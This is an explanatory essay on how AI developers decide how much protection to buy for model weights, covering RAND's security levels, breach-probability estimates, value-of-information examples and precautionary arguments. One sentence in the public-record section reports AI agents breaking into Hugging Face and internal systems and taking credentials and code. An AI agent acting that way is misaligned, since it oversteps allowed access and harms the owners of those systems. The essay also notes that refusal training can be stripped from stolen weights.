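# Do precise estimates of breach probability matter when a stolen AI model could cause a catastrophe?

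## Model weight theft and the decision about how much protection to buy

The most capable AI models are expensive to make, but anyone who copies the file that stores a model has the model. Each developer therefore has to decide how well to guard that file. People who study the problem disagree about what to base that decision on, and in particular about whether careful estimates of the likelihood of theft are useful.

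### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A training program runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the network's output. The finished numbers give the model its abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND put a leading model's file size in the terabytes and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

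Anyone who wants to rebuild such a model from scratch needs the computing power, the data and the research that went into it. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building, and according to RAND, a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

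The copy is also permanent. A company can cancel a stolen password or replace a stolen key, but weights run on any suitable machine without contacting the developer, so there is nothing to switch off. The original stays where it was, which means the developer may not even notice the loss. RAND counted one leading model, "and arguably two", as irreversibly leaked. Its references are to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, and someone passed them on, so these were leaks and not break-ins. The result was the same: neither company could get its file back. (None of this matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Guarding one copy of those would be pointless.)

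A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Customers normally reach a model through the developer's own servers, where the company can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. None of these controls apply to a private copy. The model is still trained to decline certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove that training too, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The developer can cut off customers who use cleverly written prompts to make a model misbehave, but it can't cut off a thief, who has what *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls a "fully unconstrained copy".

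### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight protection uses a scale that RAND researchers drew up after interviewing about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | RAND's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
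| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | "can likely thwart" |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | "can likely thwart most" |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | "can likely thwart" |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | "can likely thwart most" |
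| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets all the requirements for SL1 to SL3. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) likens an operation by the most capable attackers to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Maximal protection means protection against such operations, which is roughly SL5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes this.

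None of the five definitions contains a number. "Likely" might mean 60% or 95%, and "most" implies that some operations succeed without indicating how many. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most operations, which is weaker than saying it will probably stop the attacker. A developer that reached SL5 would therefore still face some chance of theft, which the scale does not quantify.

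A second gap is between the definition of a security level and the measures a company takes to reach it. RAND defines each level by which attackers it stops, but its practical benchmark is a list of measures based on what experts guessed to be the minimum. RAND warns that these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure listed for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal gang that RAND would expect SL3 to stop.

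RAND scored 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to the rough likelihood that a single operation could carry the method out. It assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus whatever specific defence the method is meant to defeat. It also counted an attack as a success if it helped the thief, even if the weights were still out of reach. Multiplying these scores together therefore would not give the probability that a particular developer's model will be stolen.

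### What a breach probability is a probability of

Breach probability is the chance that a given class of attacker obtains the weights within a stated period, under stated protection. An estimate that omits the attacker, the period or the protection means very little.

Suppose a head of security tells the board that the chance of theft is 10%. One director takes this as the chance in the coming year, and another as the chance over the company's five-year plan. If 10% is the yearly chance and it stays constant, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If 10% is the five-year chance, the yearly chance is about 2%. A third director is thinking of criminals and a fourth of a foreign intelligence service, which would have a different chance of success. The board is meeting to choose between the company's current defences and others it might buy, but nobody has asked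 which of these the 10% applies to.

The number also runs together two questions, whether anyone will try and whether they will succeed. For a single operation,

breach probability = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

A 10% chance of a breach this year can describe very different situations. The head of security might believe that a state has a 20% chance of mounting a serious operation and that such an operation would work half the time, or that an attempt is certain and has a 10% chance of working. In the first case, the company is relying on not being a target. If its next model is good enough to attract a determined state, an attempt becomes certain and the breach probability rises to 50%, even though the defences haven't changed.

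A company that stops nine theft attempts in ten is still at risk from repeated attempts. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attempts are likely, and it describes the leading cyber nations in the SL4 row as able to run such operations more than 100 times a year across all their targets. If three attempts each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But independence is a strong assumption. If the 10% instead reflects doubt about whether the defences contain a hole that any competent team would find, the three attempts succeed or fail together, and the total stays at 10%. Real cases presumably fall between 10% and 27%, or above 27% if the attackers learn from each failure.

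Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 10% yearly chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million a year. If a theft could turn out in several ways, the average loss per theft is the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, 99 thefts in 100 cost $2 billion because a competitor catches up, and one in 100 costs $1 trillion because the thief uses the model to cause a catastrophe. The average loss per theft is then about $12 billion, and more than four fifths of it comes from the one case in 100. The expected loss is about $1.2 billion a year if the breach probability is 10% a year, and about $120 million if it is 1%.

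### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The obvious way to estimate the chance of theft is to count past cases, and here the public count is zero.

So far as published reports show, that was still true in early December 2026, although there were several related security incidents that year. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders used Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access, with the help of information from a hack of the recruitment company Mercor. Such unauthorised use is much less serious than possession of a copy, because the developer still controls the model and can end the access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents broke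 into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and into OpenAI's internal systems, and took credentials and private code. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covered a break-in at OpenAI by three security researchers in India.

Some rivals imitate a model without stealing its weights. They use distillation, which means sending the model large numbers of queries and training their own model on the answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers this a weakness that existing defences against theft do not cover. CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese entities doing it at scale. Distillation can reduce the value of a developer's weights even if they are perfectly guarded, which is a reason to leave it out of any estimate of breach probability.

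A developer can perhaps take some comfort from the count of zero known thefts if the attackers are criminals, who often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or selling what they took, but much less if they are states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

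The record is also short. Suppose five leading developers each had a four-year record, for a total of twenty developer-years, and every theft would have come to light. Even with no thefts in that time, the annual breach probability per developer could be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If some thefts could have gone unnoticed, the upper bound would be higher.

### The dispute

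Developers therefore have to choose a level of protection without a known frequency of breaches, and people disagree about how much effort to put into estimating the breach probability. Some argue that the possible loss is so large that every plausible probability justifies maximal protection, so refining the estimate wastes time. Others argue that developers have limited budgets and need careful estimates to rank one control against another. A third group would settle for rough estimates and use decision rules that tolerate error. They would look for a robust choice, an option that does acceptably well across all the probabilities they consider plausible. Which group is right depends partly on whether that plausible range contains a switching point, a breach probability at which the best choice changes from one level of protection to another.

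## How to calculate what a better estimate is worth

Everyone in this dispute can accept that a better estimate of breach probability improves a developer's choice only if it could lead the developer to buy a different level of protection. If the developer would buy the same protection regardless, the estimate might still reassure a regulator, but it has no value for the decision.

The Stanford professor Ronald Howard built a theory of information value on this idea in 1966. *The Value of Information in War* illustrates the theory with someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Rain would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. If an umbrella costs $20, buying one is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above a switching point of 4%, because 4% of $500 is $20. A perfect forecast would save the $20 on the nine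 days in ten that turn out dry, so it is worth $18 on average. A vaguer forecast that could only move the chance from 10% to either 5% or 15% is worth nothing, because both figures are above 4% and the person would buy the umbrella anyway.

### Perfect and imperfect information

The expected value of perfect information is the improvement in the average result if the decider learns the truth before choosing. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013), following Howard, defines it as the most that a decider would pay to learn the truth before acting. For someone who cares only about average costs, the two definitions give the same number. Write C(a, p) for the expected cost of option a when the breach probability is p, and E for an average over the values that p might have. Then

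value of perfect information = minₐ E[C(a, p)] − E[minₐ C(a, p)].

In the first term, the developer chooses one option without knowing p. In the second, the developer learns p and then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for that value. The difference is never negative, because a developer who learns p can still choose the option they would have chosen without knowing it.

Another way to reach the same figure is to calculate the average opportunity loss from deciding now. Opportunity loss is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and its average equals the value of perfect information. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), a reissue of their 1961 textbook, covers the two concepts together.

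Real studies leave some doubt. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, might make a high breach probability more or less plausible, but it won't reveal p. If s stands for the study's result, then

value of imperfect information = minₐ E[C(a, p)] − E[minₐ E[C(a, p) | s]],

where the inner average uses the developer's revised beliefs after seeing s. This can't exceed the value of perfect information. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, which applies the method to global catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, therefore uses the perfect figure as an upper limit on research spending. If even a perfect answer is worth less than a study costs, nobody needs to work out how good the study is.

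*How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk* (Hubbard and Seiersen, 2023) applies quantitative risk analysis to computer security. *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (Analytics, 2016), a review of the first edition, describes Hubbard's procedure. The analyst starts with how good a forecast would be with perfect information, looks for the gaps in knowledge that weaken the forecast most, and calculates what more information would be worth in each area.

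### An invented example with three options

Suppose a developer can keep its current defences (the baseline), buy strong protection or buy maximal protection. The figures below are fictional. The breach probability p is the yearly chance of theft with the baseline defences, L is the loss from a theft, and money is in billions of dollars.

| Option | Yearly cost | Breach probability | Total expected cost per year |
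|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | p | pL |
| Strong | 0.5 | p ÷ 2 | 0.5 + 0.5pL |
| Maximal | 10 | p ÷ 10 | 10 + 0.1pL |

A switching point is where two of the totals are equal. Baseline and strong protection cost the same when pL = 0.5 + 0.5pL, or pL = 1. Strong and maximal protection cost the same when 0.5 + 0.5pL = 10 + 0.1pL, or pL = 23.75. So the developer should stay at baseline if its expected loss there is under $1 billion a year, buy strong protection if that loss is between $1 billion and $23.75 billion, and buy maximal protection if it is higher.

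Dividing these amounts by the loss gives probabilities. The switching points are 0.5% and about 11.9% if a theft would cost $200 billion, and 0.01% and about 0.24% if it would cost $10 trillion.

Now suppose the experts' estimates of p run from 2% to 30%. How much this wide range matters depends on the loss. With a $200 billion loss, the whole range is above 0.5%, which rules out baseline protection, but the upper switching point of 11.9% falls inside the range, so the choice between strong and maximal protection remains unsettled. With a $10 trillion loss, even the lowest estimate is more than eight times the new upper switching point. Experts who believe 2% and 30% should both vote for maximal protection, so they have no practical reason to settle their disagreement.

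Maximal protection is the best choice at every breach probability from 2% to 30% if a theft would cost more than about $1.2 trillion, and at no probability in that range if it would cost less than about $79 billion. Between those two amounts, the choice between strong and maximal protection depends on the breach probability. For losses from about $3.3 billion to $50 billion, the breach probability determines whether strong protection is worth buying.

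To price the estimate, the developer also needs to say how likely each value of p is. Suppose p is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, and the loss is $200 billion.

| Expected cost per year ($ billion) | If p is 5% | If p is 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Strong | 5.5 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| Maximal | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Cheapest option once p is known | 5.5 | 15 | 10.25 |

Without further information, maximal protection is the best choice, at $13 billion a year. A developer who knew p would buy strong protection if p were 5% and maximal protection if it were 25%, for an average of $10.25 billion a year. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $2.75 billion a year. Calculating the opportunity loss gives the same answer, because half the time maximal protection costs $5.5 billion more than necessary.

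With a $10 trillion loss, maximal protection has an expected cost of $60 billion a year if p is 5% and $260 billion if p is 25%. Strong protection costs $250.5 billion and $1,250.5 billion, respectively. Maximal protection is cheaper in both cases, so learning p is worth nothing, even though the sums at stake are far larger. Finkel (2012), in a commentary on *Understanding the Value of Business Information*, warns against assuming that every big decision deserves a lot of research, and says it is time to "stop dithering and act" once no possible finding could change the choice.

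Finkel had applied the method to an example from environmental regulation with the same structure. A pollutant kills an unknown number of people a year, and an agency can do nothing, order controls that cost $10 million and prevent 80% of the deaths, or order controls that cost $20 million and prevent 96%. At $1 million per life, the switching points are 12.5 and 62.5 deaths a year. The agency's estimate averages 29.6 deaths, which favours the $10 million controls, but it is so uncertain that these controls have only about a one-in-five chance of being the best option. Perfect information is worth about $8 million a year, roughly half the $15.9 million expected cost of the best choice without it. If the agency knew only that the number was between 12.5 and 62.5, a more precise estimate would be worth nothing, because the $10 million controls are the best option throughout that range.

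### How good a study has to be

Suppose the developer with a $200 billion loss can commission a study that correctly identifies whether p is 5% or 25% four times out of five. If the result is 5%, the developer's average estimate falls from 15% to 9%, which is below the switching point of 11.9%, so strong protection becomes the better choice. If the result is 25%, the average rises to 21% and maximal protection remains the better choice. The study lowers the expected cost from $13 billion to $11.85 billion a year, so it is worth $1.15 billion a year.

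In this example, a study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing. Even when it points to 5%, the developer's average estimate falls only to 13%, which is still above the 11.9% threshold for buying maximal protection. A study has to be right about 66% of the time before it can change the developer's choice. Paying for a modest improvement in an estimate can therefore waste money, even where a perfect estimate would be worth billions.

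Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives an example from oil exploration. A company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company is indifferent to risk, knowing the well's true value before drilling is worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. By Bickel's formula, the survey is worth about $0.83 million, so the company shouldn't buy it. Bickel has found that students and practitioners are persuaded by the intuitive but mistaken argument that the survey is half as good as perfect information and so worth about $2 million.

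The value of an estimate also depends on how close the decision is. If the two possible values of p stay twenty percentage points apart but average 11.9%, where strong and maximal protection cost the same, perfect information is worth $4 billion a year, up from $2.75 billion. If the values are 15% and 35%, it is worth nothing. Bickel cites a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman that, when there are two options and the range of estimates shifts without changing shape, perfect information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options.

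The value of a better estimate also depends on the available options. Suppose a vendor offers the developer a fourth package, which costs $3 billion a year and cuts the breach probability by three quarters. With p at 5% or 25% and a $200 billion loss, its expected cost is $5.5 billion or $15.5 billion, which averages $10.5 billion. That is only $0.25 billion more than the developer could achieve by knowing p. There is now little reason to study p, because the new package is close to the best choice at either value. But Finkel points out that extra options sometimes make information more valuable, and Bickel cites a 1981 proof by Hilton that there is no general rule.

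### The cost of waiting

While a study runs, the developer's models have only the protection already in place. With a $200 billion loss and p equally likely to be 5% or 25%, a year at baseline has an expected cost of $30 billion, compared with $15.5 billion for a year of strong protection. Waiting a year at baseline therefore has an expected cost $14.5 billion higher, which is over five times what a perfect estimate is worth in a year.

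The developer doesn't need the estimate to decide to buy strong protection, which beats baseline whenever p is above 0.5%. Nobody in the example believes p is that low. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares such choices to switching off the light when leaving a room. Doing so very slightly reduces the risk from global warming and costs almost nothing, so nobody needs a rigorous analysis first. Strong protection costs half a billion dollars, but the same logic applies. The developer should buy it first, then study the remaining choice between strong and maximal protection.

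The case for buying maximal protection while the study runs depends on whether the developer can reverse the decision later. The table compares four plans over five years, assuming that a perfect study takes one year and that each year's models are equally valuable to a thief.

| Plan | Expected cost over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Stay at baseline during the study, then choose | 71 |
| Buy maximal protection now, with no way to cancel | 65 |
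| Buy strong protection during the study, then choose | 56.5 |
| Buy maximal protection now, and downgrade if p is 5% | 54 |

Protection against the most capable states presumably involves buildings and hardware that the developer can't return for a refund. In that case, starting with strong protection is $8.5 billion cheaper than committing to maximal protection immediately. If the developer could instead pay for maximal protection year by year, it should buy it at once and cancel if the study produced a low estimate. Staying at baseline is the worst plan in the table, even worse than an irreversible commitment to maximal protection that has a 50% chance of being unnecessary.

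Health authorities face a similar choice when a drug company applies with incomplete trial results. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, distinguishes between approving a treatment while researchers collect more data and delaying the decision until the data arrive. Delaying makes more sense if the treatment involves large unrecoverable costs or if approval would be hard to reverse. When judging whether a study is worthwhile, Vervaart counts against it the cost of the research and the health benefits that patients lose while they wait. For a developer, the equivalent of those lost benefits is the extra risk of theft during the study.

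*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises work in the economics of security that treats a security investment as an option a firm can exercise now or later. In this work, greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. This argument for delay applies quite well to the irreversible part of maximal protection. It doesn't justify delaying strong protection, because in the example no plausible finding would make the developer regret going beyond baseline.

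A quick, rough study can also be better than a slow, precise one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compared a one-year test of a chemical's toxicity with a more precise test that takes five years. In one scenario, a regulator who weighed health benefits against control costs was better off with no test than with the five-year one, because people remained exposed while the regulator waited. In some other scenarios, the extra precision was worth the delay. Suppose the developer in the example has a study that is right four times in five and takes three months. Over five years, with strong protection in place during the research, a perfect study would be better only if it took less than about twenty months.

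Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator who acts only when at least 95% sure that a risk exceeds a fixed target. This regulator may be unable to decide while the uncertainty lasts, and the risk continues in the meantime. A regulator who compares expected costs can always act on the current evidence. A board that refuses to pay for protection until someone proves the threat is like the regulator who insists on 95% certainty, and it has chosen baseline, perhaps without realizing it.

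If the loss would be $10 trillion, a year of strong protection has an expected cost about $590 billion higher than a year of maximal protection, and the study that the developer is waiting for is worth nothing. The only reason to start with strong protection would be that maximal protection takes time to build.

### Assumptions behind the example

The developer in the example is risk neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $200 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. A company that would be bankrupted by the larger loss might pay more than $2 billion to avoid the gamble. It should switch from strong to maximal protection at a breach probability below 11.9%, because maximal protection leaves a smaller chance of disaster. The effect of risk aversion on the value of information is harder to predict. In Bickel's oil example, it raises the amount a company would pay for perfect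 information from $3.96 million to $4.90 million, but it can also reduce that amount by making one option the obvious choice.

The example also treats the loss as known. RAND's *A Methodology for Quantifying the Value of Cybersecurity Investments in the Navy* found existing economic models of security hard to apply to the Navy, partly because they require losses to be expressed in money. That is even harder to do for catastrophes. Barrett cites published values for preventing a global catastrophe, which range from $10 billion to infinity, and avoids choosing among them by measuring how much each dollar spent reduces the risk.

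When the loss from a theft is uncertain, it may be a better subject for research than the breach probability. Suppose the developer thinks a theft is equally likely to cost $50 billion or $350 billion, which still averages $200 billion, regardless of whether p is 5% or 25%. Learning p alone is still worth $2.75 billion a year, but learning the loss alone is worth $3.25 billion. In *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (Analytics, 2014), Hubbard and a co-author report that across more than 80 decision analyses, clients had almost always been measuring something other than what would most have helped them decide. The cases come from Hubbard's own consulting firm, which sells help with this problem, but the mistake is easy to make. Security staff know how to study breaches, but the developer may have nobody whose job is to study what a thief would do with the model.

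The price of maximal protection is just as uncertain, and some people doubt that such protection is available at any price. With a $200 billion loss, the switching point between strong and maximal protection falls from 11.9% to 5.6% if maximal protection costs $5 billion a year, and rises to 24.4% if it costs $20 billion. With a $10 trillion loss, the switching point stays below 0.5% at either price, so maximal protection remains the better choice across the whole range of 2% to 30%.

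Finally, the attackers in the example behave the same way whatever the developer does, so strong protection always halves the breach probability and maximal protection always cuts it by 90%. Real attackers might give up and go after a competitor, or they might put in more people and money. If they responded to maximal protection by trying harder, and it then cut the breach probability by only 70%, the switching point for a $200 billion loss would double to about 24%. Strong protection would then be the better choice on current estimates, and perfect information about p would be worth only $0.25 billion a year. The developer would learn more from studying how attackers respond to better defences than from measuring how often they would get past the existing ones.

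## The case that any plausible probability justifies maximal protection

With $10 trillion at stake, the hypothetical developer had no use for a better estimate of breach probability. Some people think the developers of the most capable models are already in that position or soon will be. If so, those developers should stop refining their estimates and spend the money on security.

### The argument in premises

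1. Theft of a sufficiently capable model could cause a vast loss that nobody can reverse.
2. No credible estimate puts the chance of theft by a capable state below the switching point for maximal protection.
3. Maximal protection is available, it would prevent a good share of those thefts, and its cost is small beside the loss.
4. A better estimate has value for the decision only if it could change what the developer buys.
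5. So the developer should buy maximal protection, and refining the estimate has no value for that decision.

This argument is a reconstruction from sources that mostly make narrower points. The vast loss comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which treats stolen weights as one route to new biological or chemical weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The principle about when an estimate has value comes from Howard's theory. But the claim that every credible estimate lies above the switching point is an inference. RAND reports a good deal about what states can do, but it doesn't give a breach probability or work out what one would justify. RAND also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, which contradicts the claim that maximal protection is available.

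The premise about cost needs care, because a cost can be small beside the loss and still not be worth paying. Maximal protection is the better choice when

breach probability × loss × extra share of thefts prevented > extra cost.

In the three-option example, maximal protection costs $9.5 billion a year more than strong protection and prevents a further 40% of the thefts that would happen at baseline. The extra cost is about a thousandth of a $10 trillion loss, but if the annual breach probability at baseline were one in a thousand, the extra protection would save only $4 billion a year on average. The savings exceed the extra cost only if that probability is above about 0.24%, so the developer needs some assurance that it is.

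The public record can't set a lower limit on the probability of a breach, because a record of no thefts is compatible with a probability of zero. That limit has to come from evidence about attackers, and RAND's evidence is fairly strong. It cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. States reuse their tools and access, so each additional operation costs them much less than its full price. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. RAND believed in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

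Doubt about the analysis also raises low estimates. Suppose a security team calculates a breach probability of 0.01% a year, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its analysis is wrong and the true figure is 5%. Its overall estimate is then about 0.5%, twice the switching point of 0.24%. To justify an estimate below the switching point, the team would have to be more than 95% sure of its analysis, and few teams could be that sure about attackers who keep their methods secret. This is probably the best support for the claim that no credible estimate is low enough to matter. The argument only works when the switching point is very low, though, and for a $200 billion loss it is 11.9%.

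### Choosing protection without measuring the risk

Donn Parker, an American computer security specialist, argued in 2007 that nobody can measure the risk of rare attacks. Chuvakin (2009), in *Donn Parker's "Risks of Risk-Based Security" Summarized*, quotes the contrast Parker began from. A company can easily justify spending money to stop frequent losses such as virus attacks, because these are certainties. Spending to stop fraud, espionage and sabotage is harder to justify, for reasons that also apply closely to theft of model weights. The frequency and impact of these attacks depend on enemies whose skills, aims and knowledge the defender doesn't know. Enemies who find one way blocked often try another, so a control that reduces one risk may increase a different one. Victims also tend to keep their losses confidential, which leaves analysts with too little data.

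Parker wanted companies to practise due diligence instead, by doing better than similar organisations, exceeding what standards and the law require, and adopting both reputable controls and newer, more powerful ones. Parker also thought that risk calculations gave managers an easy excuse to accept weaknesses in exchange for other benefits. TaoSecurity's *Risk-Based Security is the Emperor's New Clothes* (2006) quotes Parker's story of a security chief who performed risk assessments backwards, starting from what he already knew. Even a precise-looking estimate can't improve the decision if it is produced that way.

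All this supports maximal protection less than it first seems to. Nobody can show that a risk is above the switching point if they can't measure it. A defender of maximal protection has to claim that people can set a rough lower limit on a risk they can't measure. That claim is reasonable, but Parker's scepticism leaves little room for it. Due diligence also takes its standard largely from other companies. SecurityInfoWatch's critique of Parker, *The End of Risk Analysis?*, quotes a passage that calls the method "quick, low cost" and bases the choice of safeguards on "what others are already doing". If leading AI companies are at or just below SL3, a developer could do better than all its rivals and still be far from SL5. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why I'm Skeptical of "Due Diligence" Based Security* (2010) adds that if risk management is infeasible, security based on diligence is no more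 realistic. A company still has to decide how much diligence is enough and which attackers to protect against.

American nuclear regulators set security requirements by describing an attacker that a site must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* (eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. They may come by land or water, in one group or several, and the site must also prepare for vehicle bombs and a cyber attack. The same description covers sabotage of a reactor and theft of material that could be used in a bomb. The rule gives no probability of an attack, so an operator can't cut most of its guards by arguing that one is unlikely.

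In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that it chose the largest attacker it believed a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It accepts a 1987 court ruling that the law forbids it to consider economic factors when deciding how much protection is adequate. It may consider costs only when working out the details of how sites should comply. This is quite close to the view that some losses are too serious to weigh against the cost of preventing them.

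But the Commission did use probabilities when it decided what kind of attacker to plan for. It analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks, and its staff considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. It did not try to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. About 820 public comments asked it to consider steel barriers or similar protection for reactors against aircraft, but it refused. It left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal bodies, and considered the existing measures at the plants sufficient. Its studies of a limited number of plants had found a low likelihood that an attack from the air would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

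A regulator who copied this approach for AI might therefore stop short of maximal protection. Since 1967, the US has excused nuclear operators from defending against "enemies of the state", a rule aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The equivalent for model weights might require a developer to defeat criminals, insiders and routine state espionage, and leave the top-priority operations of the most capable states to the government. It is unclear how well this would work, because a government might find it much harder to guard a company's computers from outside than to patrol the sky above a power station.

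### When the loss would be ruin

A more radical form of the argument has no switching point. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that cost-benefit analysis fails when an action could cause ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss, such as human extinction. They count harm over its whole duration, so permanent destruction is an infinite harm. Multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. On this view, it makes no difference whether the breach probability is 30%, 2% or one in a billion.

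Taleb and colleagues also point out that small risks accumulate. Someone who survives a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin will find it just as reasonable to take the same chance again, and if they keep taking it, they will eventually be ruined. This is true, but it can take a long time. At one in 10,000 a year, the total chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 6,900 years. At 2% a year, it takes 34 years. Any one model is at the frontier for much less than 34 years, so repetition matters mainly for the industry as a whole, in which several companies take the risk again with each new generation of models.

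Their third argument is that uncertainty calls for more caution because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. This seems right for the size of the loss. If a developer is less sure how bad a theft would be, it should give more weight to the possibility of ruin. The argument is only partly right for the breach probability. Doubt can raise a very low estimate, as it did for the security team that might have missed something. But if the average stays the same, so does the expected loss. For example, a breach probability that is equally likely to be 5% or 25% gives the same expected loss as one known to be 15%.

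Theft of weights may not count as ruin. Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, because the damage from an accident would be local. A theft that let a competitor catch up would be expensive, but the world would recover. Stolen weights can spread beyond recall, as Taleb and colleagues fear genetically modified crops could, but the spread of a file is not in itself a catastrophe. The principle applies only if someone's use of the file could cause harm close to the end of civilisation.

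Even then, an infinite loss doesn't justify maximal protection. A developer at SL5 would still face some chance of theft, so the expected loss would be infinite, just as it would be with weaker protection or none. Taleb and colleagues would have people avoid the action or change it so that ruin is impossible. For a developer, that presumably means not making the model. (If doing without the model could also be catastrophic, there are infinities on both sides and the method gives no answer.) Someone who wants to keep the model and protect it could instead try to make ruin as unlikely as possible, but that rule wouldn't justify stopping at SL5. The case for maximal protection is stronger if the loss is enormous but finite.

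### Security requirements tied to capability

Developers already choose security levels without multiplying by the chance of an attack. In 2024, RAND noted that multiple AI companies had published policies that tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic plans to do whether or not other companies follow them. The plans refer to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's own standard, which is distinct from RAND's SL3.

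| What the model can do | Security Anthropic recommends for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
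| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, for example in AI | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |

This has the same form as the argument for maximal protection. The model's capabilities determine how much harm a thief could cause, and the possible harm determines how much security is required. Neither step requires an estimate of how likely theft is.

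However, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, one level below maximal protection, even for a model that could automate AI research. It also says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. If one developer paused to build stronger defences while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. The dominance argument omits this effect because it covers only one developer's loss. A developer who believes rivals will soon have an equally dangerous but badly guarded model may think maximal protection would prevent only a small part of the harm.

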